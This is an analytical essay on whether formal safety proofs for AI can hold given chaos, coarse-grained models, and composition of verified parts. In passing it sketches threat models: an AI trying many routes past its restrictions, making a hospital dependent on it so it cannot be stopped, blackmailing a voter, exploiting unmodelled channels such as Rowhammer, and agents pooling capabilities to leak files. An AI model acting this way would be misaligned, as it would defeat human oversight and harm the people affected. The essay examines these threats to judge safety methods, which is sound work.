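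But the search used weather data from after the start of each forecast, so nobody could have found these starting conditions in time. Some of the improvement also came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. At four days, the adjusted conditions cut the error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather. Even if the atmosphere is more predictable than Lorenz thought, a safety proof has to cover every starting state consistent with the measurements, and most of those lead to worse forecasts than the adjusted one.

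### Three replies to the chaos objection

Dalrymple and colleagues first reply that a world model can and should include uncertainty about itself, which the verifier then takes into account. This keeps a guarantee from overstating what the model can predict, but it doesn't make the guarantee strong, because beyond the prediction horizon the model can give little more than the usual range of weather for the season.

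Suppose an AI schedules a crane lift five weeks ahead, and dangerous gusts occur on 2% of days at that time of year. The AI cannot use the model to prove that the risk is much below 2%, which is 200 times Dalrymple's example of one in ten thousand. But if the AI can cancel the lift on the day, the proof needs to cover only the next few hours.

Probabilities can still be very useful. Palmer says relief agencies now choose a threshold in advance and send food, medicine and shelter when the forecast probability of extreme weather exceeds it. How far ahead the weather can be predicted also varies from day to day. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) reports that the butterfly effect is intermittent and that a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions can signal it in advance. An AI could therefore postpone risky actions when these forecasts diverge, but this protection depends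 on the model's forecasts varying as much as the real possibilities do.

They also argue that if the world is predictable enough for an AI to carry out dangerous plans reliably, it is predictable enough for a safety model. This is convincing when the plan depends on a predictable mechanism, such as a toxin's effect on cells. It fails when the AI succeeds by adjusting to events as they happen, because the AI could then pursue a harmful goal for months without forecasting more than a few days ahead.

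The verifier has to cover every route past the AI's restrictions, while the AI needs only one that works. If an AI can try 100 independent routes, each with a 5% chance of working, it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once, even if it can't predict which attempt will work.

A safety system can also use feedback, as the robot arm's shield does by checking each short movement. But short-range checks are not enough if a series of actions that each look harmless gradually removes the ways to stop, for example by making a hospital dependent on the AI. At every step, the specification would have to forbid the loss of those options as well as the final harm.

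Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the problem of chaos by arguing that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world. If no world model is accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, they say, presumably nothing else can ensure it either.

Dalrymple and colleagues are right that chaos gives no reason to prefer testing, since a year of trouble-free operation covers only that year's weather and human behaviour. But some safety measures need far less prediction than others. A lock that cuts the power to a robot arm will stop the arm in any weather, provided the lock works. Dalrymple and colleagues could fairly call that assumption a very small world model, but predicting a lock for a few seconds is much easier than predicting a society for a year.

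### What chaos leaves predictable

Chaos prevents exact long-range predictions, but other facts about the long run can still be provable. For example, suppose x starts between 0 and 1 and is repeatedly replaced by 4x(1 − x). If we know the starting value to only six decimal places, we can't predict x after 50 steps. But we can prove that x will always stay between 0 and 1, because 4x(1 − x) is in that range whenever x is. We also know that the long-run average of x is ½ for almost every starting value.

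The specification determines whether such facts are enough. The system is provably safe if danger begins at x = 1.1, but unsafe if danger begins at 0.9, because x spends about 20% of its time above 0.9. A verifier can reach both conclusions without predicting the sequence.

Conserved quantities provide similar bounds. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, can move chaotically, but if it has no motor and nobody pushes it, it can never rise above the height its initial energy allows. The simplified turbulent flow that Valadão and colleagues studied is also chaotic, yet it conserves energy exactly when it has no driving force and no viscosity. Real machines gain and lose energy, so a proof would need a limit on how much energy can enter.

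Averages often remain predictable as well. In simulations of a chaotic system with two scales, *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) found that small changes in the starting state soon led to different trajectories but barely affected the large-scale averages. The differences between trajectories stopped growing once they reached the system's normal range of variation. Because averages are so much less sensitive to the starting state, a climate model can describe typical winters decades ahead, even though no weather model can predict the weather on a particular day that far ahead.

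A safety proof can rely on such averages only if the AI's actions don't change them unpredictably. The climate-stabilising AI that Dalrymple and colleagues propose would need to predict the averages of a climate that has never existed. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI models can closely reproduce the climate statistics of the simulations they were trained on. But they warn that simple data-driven models with missing variables have failed to predict how a system responds to outside changes.

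A model can also get a statistic right for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues found that three purely machine-learned weather models had realistic amounts of energy at each scale, but did not reproduce the expected transfer of energy from small scales to large ones. Such a model may not stay accurate after an intervention that alters this transfer. A model with accurate averages can also still be wrong about rare extremes, which often cause the most harm.

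Control can keep a system predictable even in unpredictable surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers already prove that controllers for robots and drones will keep them within a safe region. For a drone in gusty air, such a proof requires a limit on how strong the gusts can be, sensors that detect a deviation quickly, and motors powerful enough to correct it before the drone leaves the safe region, but it doesn't require predicting each gust. If the correction always brings the drone back far enough to withstand the next gust, the proof can cover the whole flight. No controller can steer a hurricane, so the operator of a coastal power grid has to make the grid safe another way, such as by building it to withstand the strongest plausible storm.

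## Can the laws of one scale be derived from the scale below?

A coarse description is most useful when it has its own laws, so that its present state is enough to predict its next one. For example, chemists can often predict the speed of a reaction from temperature and concentrations without knowing where any molecule is. But many coarse descriptions leave out something that affects what happens next. Modellers then have to approximate the missing part, and only some approximations have an error bound that a safety proof could use.

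### When a group of states has its own law

The simplest case is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. If a modeller sorts the states into groups, the groups form a Markov chain of their own when, for any two groups A and B, every state in A has the same total probability of moving into B. Mathematicians call this condition lumpability. With P(i, j) for the probability of moving from state i to state j, it requires that

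Σⱼ P(i, j), summed over all states j in B, is the same for every i in A.

In the earlier example of a hospital ward with 100 beds, each day an occupied bed has a 20% chance of becoming free and a free bed has a 30% chance of filling, independently of the others. The probabilities for tomorrow's number of occupied beds therefore depend only on today's number, not on which beds are occupied, so the number of occupied beds follows an exact law with 101 states.

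The law fails if ten of the beds are for intensive care and their patients have only a 5% chance of leaving. With 50 beds occupied, an average of ten patients leave if all 50 are ordinary beds, but only 8.5 if they include the ten intensive-care beds. The modeller can restore an exact law by counting the two kinds of bed separately, which takes 91 × 11 = 1,001 states. Real patients differ in far more ways, so exact lumpability is rare outside simplified models. A sound abstraction needs only a range that includes the true probabilities.

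### The closure problem

Averages can fail in the same way. For example, a detailed model might square each of two values at every step, while a coarse model keeps only their mean. The pairs (1, 1) and (0, 2) both have a mean of 1. One step later they are (1, 1) and (0, 4), with means of 1 and 2, so the present mean does not determine the next one.

The next mean equals the present mean squared plus the variance, so the modeller could track the variance too. With only two values, that is enough, because the mean and variance determine both values. But the coarse model is then no smaller than the detailed one. With a million values, the next variance also depends on the average of the fourth powers, the next value of that average depends on the eighth powers, and so on. The modeller may need as many averages as there are values before the equations form a complete set. The closure problem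 is to find a complete set of equations that is still small.

We can still put correct bounds on the mean, but they soon become too wide to use. If both values lie between 0 and 2 and their mean is 1, the mean after one step must lie between 1 and 2, after two steps between 1 and 8, and after three between 1 and 128.

Some averages do obey an exact law. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give an example with n inputs X and m outputs Y, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a disturbance V. If the weights attached to each input add up to the same total, a, then the averages satisfy

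Ȳ = (an/m) X̄ + V̄.

In an epidemic, this would mean that every infected person infects the same number of others, wherever they are. If each infects two, 100 cases lead to 200 more, however the cases are spread across the country. But if an infected person in a city infects three others and one in a village infects one, 100 cases could lead to anywhere from 100 to 300 more, depending on how many are in cities. A model that keeps only the national total can't predict where in that range the number will fall.

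### Ways to close a coarse model

One remedy is to keep only variables that change much more slowly than the ones left out. This is separation of time scales. Suppose the temperature y at the edge of a chemical reactor follows the temperature x at its centre according to

dy/dt = (x − y)/τ,

and x never changes faster than v degrees per second. Once any initial difference has died away, the two temperatures differ by at most vτ. If τ is one second and v is 0.1, one temperature describes the whole reactor to within 0.1 degrees. A theorem by the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov extends the idea to many other systems. Over a fixed period, the error goes to zero as the fast part gets faster, provided the fast part is stable.

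These bounds hold only while the slow variables stay slow. If a runaway reaction heats the centre by 50 degrees per second, the edge can lag by 50 degrees. Accidents often happen fast, so this remedy can fail when a guarantee is most needed.

In his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described a related kind of system, which he called nearly decomposable. The parts of such a system behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run each part affects the others only through its overall state. His example was a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions, so heat evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. If the temperature gap between two cubicles halves every hour and the gap between two rooms shrinks by 1% an hour, then after ten hours an initial gap of ten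 degrees is 0.01 degrees between the cubicles but still nine between the rooms. From then on, one temperature per room is enough to describe the building.

Simon and the economist Albert Ando had already proved that, for linear systems, this kind of description becomes as accurate as required if the links between the parts are weak enough. But an AI might strengthen those links. If it props open the doors between the rooms, a bound calculated for closed doors no longer holds.

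When the missing variables are not fast, a coarse model can use its own past to make up for them. A hospital model might leave out people who have caught a disease but are not yet ill, for instance, although recent admissions give a good idea of how many there are. Physicists have an exact version of this method, the Mori–Zwanzig formalism. For a coarse variable A,

dA/dt = F(A(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ K(A(t − s), s) ds + R(t).

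F gives the effect of the present state, the integral adds the effects of earlier states, and R accounts for details of the starting state that the coarse variable omits. Calculating K is usually as hard as solving the detailed model. Modellers therefore leave older states out of the integral, and they can bound the resulting error only if they can prove that the influence of past states fades over time. If that influence halves every day, ignoring states more than ten days old leaves out about 0.1% of the total.

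Engineers who model turbulence often rely on fitted closures instead. The equations for the average flow contain averages of products of velocities, which the average velocity doesn't determine, just as a mean doesn't determine a mean square. A closure replaces these products with a formula whose constants are fitted to experiments. One widely used formula treats the eddies as extra viscosity and contains the constant 0.09. It works well in flows like those it was fitted to but can be badly wrong in others. No general theorem limits the error, so fitted closures are the least suitable for a proof, although much practical engineering depends on them.

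Engineers can also build systems so that a coarse law holds. A chip designer can reason about zeros and ones because each circuit pushes its voltage into one of two separate ranges, which removes small disturbances before they accumulate. Omohundro, who with Tegmark proposed provably compliant systems, gives chips as an example of a stack of models in which each layer justifies the one above. Nobody designed cells or economies to keep their levels separate, and even in chips the separation can fail, as when a program changes data in one row of memory by repeatedly reading another.

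### Laws that survive intervention

A coarse law may predict well while nobody interferes with the system and fail as soon as an AI acts on it. Beckers and Halpern's theory of causal abstraction therefore requires a coarse model to predict the effects of interventions. Let M_L be the detailed model and M_H the coarse one. A function τ turns each detailed state into a coarse state, and another function, ω, turns each detailed intervention into a coarse one. The coarse model is an abstraction if

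τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(u′, ω(i))

for all background conditions u, with their coarse counterpart u′, and for every intervention i on a list of allowed interventions. In other words, intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising the intervention and then running the coarse model.

Whether a coarse model works depends heavily on which interventions are allowed. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 people vote on a proposition, and a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The voters form three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. A coarse model that keeps only the three group totals and the winner works perfectly if the advertisements are the only interventions. But it has no equivalent for making voter 3 vote yes, because the group's total still depends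 on the other 32 voters.

In another example, the coarse model describes a moving object by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its mass, speed and height. Changing the mass alone alters both energies by amounts that depend on the speed and height, which the coarse model does not contain. Beckers and Halpern solve this by allowing only interventions that set the mass, speed and height all at once.

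For a safety proof, the list of allowed interventions has to include everything the AI could do, whereas a scientist can reasonably leave out interventions they will never perform. An election model that is exact for advertising could still be wrong about what happens when an AI blackmails a single voter. Short lists also make the test too easy to pass. Beckers and Halpern show that, under an earlier definition, two unrelated models can each count as an exact transformation of the other if the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. Agreement on a few tested actions is therefore weak evidence that a coarse model will be right about new ones.

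Beckers and Halpern prove that one version of these links can be chained, which makes the theory attractive for multi-scale models. If such links connect molecules to cells and cells to organs, a link from molecules to organs follows. According to the survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), later work expressed the equivalence of causal models in the language of category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple wants to use category theory to connect scientific theories at different scales.

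Few real models satisfy the exact condition. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extends the theory to models that satisfy it only roughly. Its main example is El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. The detailed model contains wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points near the equator, while the coarse model has one variable for wind and one for temperature. Ideally, all detailed wind patterns with the same coarse wind value would have the same effect on the coarse temperature variable. A model that other researchers had learned from data came close to this ideal. A safety proof would require knowing the largest discrepancy over all wind patterns, because an AI able to influence the wind might produce the least typical one.

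### Do physicists know the laws at the bottom?

A chain of derivations also needs a starting point. In August 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification would not soon provide strong guarantees against the AI threats that matter most, partly because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he added, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. He cites, for example, a project in which Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 billion terabytes, and a map of the brain's wiring still wouldn't record what each cell was doing.

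Omohundro replied that science has a complete formal understanding of the relevant fundamental laws. He cited *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (Carroll, 2021), which argues that physicists know the laws underlying everyday life. These laws, called the Core Theory, combine the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity.

The argument depends on the fact that an effective field theory comes with an estimate of where it applies. Such a theory describes events below a certain energy and leaves out the details of what happens above it. *The Hierarchy Problem* (2020), an introduction to the subject, compares this to studying a ball without modelling its atoms. The omitted physics enters the equations as a series of corrections that shrink with powers of E/Λ, where E is the energy of the process and Λ is the energy above which the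 theory may need replacing. The estimate comes from these corrections. Newton's law of gravity has no equivalent, so nobody could have known its limits in advance.

Accelerators have thoroughly tested particle collisions up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts (eV), and Carroll uses this energy as Λ. Chemical reactions typically involve a few eV per particle, so E/Λ is less than one billionth. Even if everyday life is defined generously enough to include the nuclear reactions inside the Sun, its energies stay below 10⁹ eV.

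Carroll also considers whether unknown particles or forces could affect everyday objects. Such a particle would have to interact with ordinary matter, so collisions between ordinary particles could create it. Measurements at CERN rule out unknown particles of moderate mass that interact at least as strongly as neutrinos do. This threshold is very low, since only about one of the roughly 10²¹ neutrinos that pass through a person in a lifetime interacts with the body. Any new force with a range above a tenth of a millimetre would have to be weaker than gravity.

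Carroll offers this strong argument as good reason for belief, but says explicitly that it is not a proof. It assumes, for example, that the coefficients of the correction terms are not enormous. A verifier could therefore use the Core Theory only as an axiom. Carroll also says it would be "ludicrous" to claim that anyone understands the correct theory of all the higher levels. So Omohundro is probably right about the fundamental laws, but Dickson's objection still applies to most of the levels above them.

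Omohundro acknowledges two gaps just above the lowest scale. Physicists cannot yet formally justify the step from the equations of quantum mechanics to the statistics of measurements, or the step from moving particles to the laws of heat and gases. The second step usually assumes molecular chaos, meaning that the velocities of two molecules are unrelated before they collide. Omohundro would add both steps as axioms and watch for an AI that controlled matter finely enough to violate them.

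In 2025, Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma made progress on molecular chaos when they derived equations of fluid motion from the collisions of tiny hard spheres. Their proof shows that a rigorous derivation across scales is possible, but it covers an idealised dilute gas in the limit of infinitely many particles, so it doesn't apply to liquid water.

### Knowing the laws and computing with them

A commenter discussing Omohundro's reply also used water as a test case, arguing that nobody really knows what the Standard Model predicts about everyday materials because the calculations are far too large. According to the commenter, someone who had studied quantum field theory but had never seen ice could not predict the details of how water freezes under pressure. The commenter said that engineers use approximations specific to each application, fill the gaps with measurements, and overbuild to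 suppress effects they cannot derive.

Another commenter, who had worked on molecular simulations, thought this understated what physicists know. They know roughly how each theory reduces to the next, what they are leaving out and why it is safe to do so. For example, no simulation of freezing water includes the gravity between molecules, because simple estimates show it is far too weak to matter. This commenter believed that a computer with unlimited power could calculate the freezing point of water from the Standard Model, but probably agreed that formal verification would fail in practice.

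Philosophers and physicists similarly disagree about whether higher-level laws follow from lower ones even in principle. *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) argues that they do, while *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020) reports an argument that they may not if the two theories have different symmetries. But both papers describe much the same practice. Lower-level calculations are often nearly impossible, so physicists build a higher-level model and may take its constants from experiments.

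Those measured constants matter more to a verifier than the philosophical question does. If engineers measure a liquid's viscosity only between 20 and 80 degrees, their data alone don't bound it at 300 degrees. A model that depends on such measurements also falls short of Level 4 in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking, which requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical laws. The model may still be excellent, but people have to trust the experiments as well as the laws.

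### How much does quantum chemistry cost?

The gap between knowing the laws and computing with them also affects Kolly and Segerie's claim that Dalrymple's world model needs only "quantum chemistry and higher levels". The commenter with experience in quantum chemistry who disputed this in 2023 said that simulations could not reliably predict whether a material would be a superconductor. The commenter added that calculating how quantum mechanics affects the motion of atomic nuclei could take days on hundreds of processor cores for a cube one nanometre wide, which would hold about 100 atoms if it contained water.

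The commenter did not think this ruled out the whole plan, because people could use strict containment when running any experiments the AI proposed. Another commenter expected a specialised AI to solve quantum chemistry, much as AlphaFold had learned to predict protein shapes.

Machine learning has since made the figures for computing time out of date for many purposes. Neural networks can learn the forces between atoms from quantum calculations and then predict them with far less computation. In May 2025, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a training set of more than 100 million quantum calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, which took about six billion processor-hours to produce. The laboratory said that models trained on such data can run 10,000 times faster than the quantum calculations.

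That speed-up is huge for a chemist but small compared with the gap between scales. If computing time is proportional to volume, a computer that could handle a cube one nanometre wide can now handle one about 22 nanometres wide. A small human cell is about 10,000 nanometres across, and a cube that wide has nearly 100 million times the volume of the 22-nanometre one. Simulating long periods is also difficult, because atoms vibrate so quickly that a simulation usually advances by about a femtosecond per step. One second therefore takes about 10¹⁵ steps, each of which depends on the one before.

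The networks' speed also doesn't put a bound on their errors. They inherit the errors of the approximate quantum method that produced their training data, and they make further errors on unfamiliar molecules, which an AI designing new drugs or materials would deliberately search for.

Biologists get around these limits by starting from a scale above atoms. Dickson cites a 2022 simulation of a very simple bacterium, containing about two billion atoms, as evidence of how far science is from simulating a human body. The simulation covered only 20 minutes of the cell's life, but following every atom for that long would have taken about 10¹⁸ steps. The researchers instead modelled how molecules spread and react, using many reaction rates from experiments. Their success is good evidence that a cell can have useful laws of its own, even when nobody can derive them from quantum chemistry. A safety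 guarantee based on such a model would depend on whether the measured rates still held after an AI added a molecule that no cell had ever contained.

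## Does safety of the parts add up to safety of the whole?

Even with reliable laws at every scale, no computer could check a whole model of vaccines, hospitals and power stations at once. A proof would have to use compositional verification, which means proving facts about the parts separately and deriving a fact about the whole from them. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI argue that this cannot establish real-world safety, because a system's safety depends on how its parts interact. A proof covers only the interactions included in the model, and a powerful AI might find others.

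### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers can rarely prove that a part is safe in every environment. Instead, they prove that if its inputs satisfy some assumption, its outputs satisfy some guarantee. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated this method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, in 1985.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, write the rule for a machine whose state is s. An input i changes the state to u(s, i), and the machine's output is v(s). Let φ be true of safe states, α of inputs that meet the assumption, and γ of outputs that meet the guarantee. The engineer has to prove that

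φ(s) and α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i)),
φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s)).

In words, a safe machine that receives acceptable input stays safe for another step, and a safe machine produces acceptable output.

To combine two machines, the engineer also checks the connections between them. If α and γ are now the assumption and guarantee for the whole system, the engineer has to prove that

γ₁ and γ₂ and α ⇒ α₁ and α₂,
γ₁ and γ₂ ⇒ γ.

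So the machines' guarantees, together with the assumption α about the outside world, must ensure that each machine gets the input it needs. If all this holds and both machines start in safe states, the whole system stays safe for as long as the outside world satisfies α.

Proving each part safe separately can take far less work than analyzing the whole system at once. Ten parts with 100 states each have 10²⁰ joint states, but the separate proofs cover only 1,000 states in total, plus the connections between the parts.

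The method also works with probabilities. Dalrymple wants certificates showing that if a condition holds for a subsystem at one time, the probability of a later result lies within a stated range. The risks then add up across parts as they do across steps. If each of ten parts has at most a one in 100,000 chance of breaking its guarantee, however the other parts behave within theirs, the chance that at least one part breaks its guarantee is at most one in 10,000.

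### Circular assumptions

Parts often depend on each other, so two safety proofs can each assume what the other proves. Suppose one proof shows that a small power grid keeps its voltage steady as long as a hospital draws less than 5 megawatts, and another shows that the hospital draws less than 5 megawatts as long as the voltage is steady. After a voltage dip, however, all the hospital's machines restart together and draw 8 megawatts.

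This is sound if each side responds only to what happened a moment earlier. If both conditions hold at the start, they hold at the next moment, and so on indefinitely. Capucci and Myers' rule has this delay built in, because an input affects only the next state.

Without the delay or the safe start, circular reasoning can fail. "If x is zero, y is zero" and "if y is zero, x is zero" are both true when x and y are both 1, so together they don't prove that either is zero. Similarly, if lightning causes one voltage dip, the hospital's surge may cause another dip, which causes another surge. Both proofs are still correct, but their assumptions no longer hold.

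It is also unsafe to rely on circular guarantees about what will eventually happen. After a blackout, a gas-fired power station might start as soon as gas arrives, while the pumps that deliver the gas start as soon as they have electricity. Both statements can be true while the power stays off forever. Capucci and Myers have a rule for safe states that doesn't cover such guarantees, but they hope to extend their theory to requirements on a system's entire behavior over time.

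### When feedback stays under control

When parts affect each other by varying amounts, engineers can use the small-gain condition to check whether the whole is stable. A system's gain is the most it can multiply a disturbance by. If two systems with gains of 0.8 and 1.1 feed into each other, each trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance by at most 0.88, so the disturbance dies away. The pair is therefore stable, even though one of the systems can amplify disturbances. With gains of 0.8 and 1.5, the product is 1.2, so engineers can't use the condition to tell whether the pair is stable.

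The second pair may still be stable, because gains measure the size of an effect and ignore its direction. For example, suppose

dx/dt = −x + 0.8y,
dy/dt = −y + 1.5x.

Here x and y reinforce each other and grow without limit. If we change +0.8y to −0.8y, y counteracts x and both settle to zero, although the gains are the same.

| Gains | Product | Small-gain condition | If x and y reinforce each other | If y pushes back against x |
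|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.1 | 0.88 | Proves stability | Stable | Stable |
| 0.8 and 1.5 | 1.2 | Proves nothing | Unstable | Stable |

Engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a number that is zero when the system is at rest and positive otherwise, much like stored energy. If it always falls, the system returns to rest, and nobody has to solve the equations. Let E₁ and E₂ be such functions for two parts, with

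dE₁/dt ≤ −E₁ + 0.8E₂,
dE₂/dt ≤ −E₂ + 1.1E₁.

The weighted sum E₁ + 0.85E₂ always falls until the system is at rest. Any other weight between 0.8 and 0.91 also works, but a weight of 1 doesn't, because E₁ + E₂ can rise when E₂ is small. If we replace 1.1 with 1.5, the weight would have to be both above 0.8 and below 0.67, so no weighted sum works.

Capucci and Myers extend assume-guarantee reasoning to Lyapunov functions, including those of nonlinear systems. Their theory uses a quantity called slack, which in effect measures how much of the parts' tendency to settle is used up by the connections. Slacks add up as systems are combined, and the proof of stability succeeds only if some of that tendency remains. In the example, once we rescale E₂ by 0.85, the connections use up about 94% of that tendency. A team certifying one part therefore can't finish its work alone, because the right scale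 for its Lyapunov function depends on the other parts.

A second rule in the paper carries a certificate from a coarse model to a detailed one, as a sound abstraction does, but it requires an exact mapping between them. The coarse model therefore needs an exact law of its own, which is rare. For stability, every departure from rest must also change the coarse model's state. An average doesn't meet this requirement, because two rooms at 10 and 30 degrees have the same average as two rooms at 20.

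These results partly answer the question from ARIA's 2023 workshop about deriving global safety from local safety. Participants wondered whether a Grothendieck construction, which assembles many local collections into one mathematical structure, could do this. Capucci and Myers, whose work ARIA funded, use a version of this construction for Lyapunov functions. They leave practical software to future work and have not yet fully developed the theory for decision processes in which an AI sees only part of the state. Their theorems assume that the parts interact only through the connections in the model.

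### Spera's theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe alone but unsafe together. The model has a finite list of capabilities and a set of rules by which anyone who has certain capabilities also gains certain others. A set of capabilities is safe if repeatedly applying the rules never produces a forbidden capability.

The proof needs only one rule, that capabilities u₁ and u₂ together produce a forbidden capability f. For example, one AI agent might be able to read a company's confidential files but not send them anywhere, while another can email outsiders but can't read the files. Each is safe alone, but together they can leak the files. This cannot happen if every rule requires just one capability, because then every capability the pair can reach is reachable by one of them alone.

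Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The theorem applies only when capabilities are never used up and agents who work together share all of them. It shows that some combinations of safe parts are unsafe, but not that most are, and it doesn't rule out proving that a particular combination is safe.

In the model, proving a combination safe is easy once all the rules are known. A verifier pools the agents' capabilities and applies the rules until they yield no new capabilities, which takes time roughly proportional to the total size of the rules. Knowing all the rules is the hard part. Testing the agents in pairs can miss dangerous combinations, because a rule may require three capabilities, each from a different agent. Testing groups of three would take many more tests, since 100 agents form 4,950 pairs but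 161,700 groups of three.

Spera also proposes listing every minimal unsafe set of capabilities in advance. An unsafe set is minimal if removing any one capability makes it safe. A combination of safe agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain one of these sets. But the list can be very long. If a forbidden capability needs 20 ingredients and there are two ways to get each one, the list has about a million sets.

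Two of the paper's other theorems contain mistakes, though neither affects the central theorem. A verifier can quickly decide whether a given set is a minimal unsafe one by checking that the set is unsafe and that removing any single capability makes it safe, but one theorem implies that this decision is generally intractable. In the paper's own example, u₂ adds only itself when it is alone but adds both itself and f when u₁ is present, which contradicts another theorem, that extra capabilities bring diminishing returns.

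Spera examined 900 records of AI agents using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one earlier capability at once, so rules of the kind the theorem relies on are common in practice. But most of these steps are harmless. For example, an agent needs both a flight and a hotel booking to issue an itinerary. The figure therefore does not measure how often agents that are safe separately become dangerous together.

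The theorem is a strong objection to checking AI agents one at a time and then connecting them freely, but a much weaker one to assume-guarantee reasoning. There, the agent that reads the files is safe only on the assumption that nothing it passes on can reach an outsider. An agent that emails outsiders can't guarantee this, so the check on the connections fails and the verifier rejects the pair.

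Spera also claims that better component design cannot fix the problem, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. If the email agent accepts only text from a fixed list of harmless messages, the two agents no longer share all their capabilities, and the rule that produced the leak no longer applies.

### A channel that the model omits

A verifier can reject a dangerous connection only if the model includes it. The best-known example of an omitted connection is Rowhammer, the memory fault mentioned earlier. In some chips, repeatedly reading one row of memory cells drains the electric charge that stores data in the rows beside it, which changes their contents.

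In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported causing Rowhammer errors in 110 of 129 memory modules. A year later, researchers at Google used these errors to take full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary program. Proving the software correct would not have prevented the attack.

Once people know about such a channel, they can add it to the model. The software's proof would then assume that rows change only when a program writes to them. The chip maker would have to guarantee this, for example by limiting how often a program can open a row before the chip restores its neighbours' charge. That limit has to change as chips change, because the most vulnerable module in the 2014 tests needed about 139,000 accesses to produce an error, while by 2020 some newer chips needed less than a tenth as many.

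Assume-guarantee reasoning handles known channels well but does not help anyone discover unknown ones. A multi-scale model may have many unknown channels, because each coarse description leaves out nearly everything about the scale below. Modellers usually leave a detail out because it rarely matters in ordinary conditions, but an AI searching for a way round its restrictions may end up outside those conditions.

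### Safe actions that cause a cascade

A system can fail even when every part meets its own safety requirement. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, where a software fault had silenced the alarms in a control room and several transmission lines sagged into trees and shut down. Their load moved to other lines. Automatic relays then disconnected one overloaded line after another, and within minutes more than 260 power plants had shut down.

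The blackout began with real faults, but most of the relays that spread it protected equipment from damage, as their designers intended. A proof that each relay would disconnect its line in dangerous conditions could have been correct.

Suppose five identical power lines share a load of 425 megawatts, so each carries 85, and each can safely carry 100. If one line fails, the other four have to carry about 106 each, so their relays disconnect them and all the power is lost.

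The operator can prevent this by keeping every line at or below 80 megawatts, because four lines can then carry the load of five. The operator can check each line against this limit without information about the others, and together the limits guarantee that one failure won't start a cascade. But someone had to analyse the whole network to find the limit. If one storm could bring down two lines, for example, it would have to be 60 megawatts.

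The same problem can arise when AI systems control many small devices. A home battery that draws 5 kilowatts is no threat to a grid, but if 100,000 of them start charging at once, they add 500 megawatts of demand, about the output of a medium-sized power station. Proving that each battery is safe on its own would not reveal this danger. A proof that the grid is safe would need a limit on how many batteries can switch at once, and the software that controls them would have to enforce that limit.

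### Properties of the whole

Some safety requirements, such as that managers act on warnings, cannot be stated for a single part such as a valve. In 2005, an explosion at the Texas City oil refinery killed 15 people. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* names the company's management and culture as important contributors. Managers did not welcome reports of safety problems, and audits found serious risks but led to no action.

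A property of the whole can still follow from facts about the parts. For example, a hospital's occupancy rate can be calculated from the state of every bed, even though no single bed has an occupancy rate. Besides the pressure in each pipe, a model of Texas City would need variables such as the time between a warning and a repair, and some account of why managers delay repairs.

This point is central to the theory of accidents developed by Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT. In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014), she calls safety "a system property, not a component property". The *STPA Handbook* says the usual approach was to break a system into components, analyse each in isolation and combine the results. The magazine Control reports Leveson's view that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because of how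 the components interact.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is probably an example. When the lander unfolded its legs during the descent, their sensors briefly signalled touchdown, as tests had shown they might. The software was supposed to turn off the engines after touchdown, but it probably turned them off about 40 metres above the ground. The software met its written requirements, which did not mention the false signal.

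In assume-guarantee terms, the software assumed that a touchdown signal meant the lander was on the ground, but the legs did not guarantee this. Checking the connection between the two would have exposed the mismatch if someone had written the assumption down. So compositional verification is good at preventing some of the kinds of accidents behind Leveson's argument.

Leveson's own method also leaves more room for proof than her slogan might suggest. It treats accidents as failures of control. Each level of a system, from the regulator and the company down to the machine, should impose constraints on the level below and receive feedback from it. One constraint might be that the power must never be on while an access door is open. Neither the door nor the power supply can enforce this alone, but an interlock that cuts the power when the door opens can, and engineers can prove that the interlock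 works.

Leveson calls properties like safety "irreducible". The blog post *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) argues that she means only that the components don't have the property themselves. Facts about the lower levels can still explain it, because it depends on how the components are arranged and how they interact. DNV's *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1* similarly maintains that components do not possess safety, and that studying them outside the system will not reveal it. Both positions allow a safety proof only if it accounts for how the components interact.

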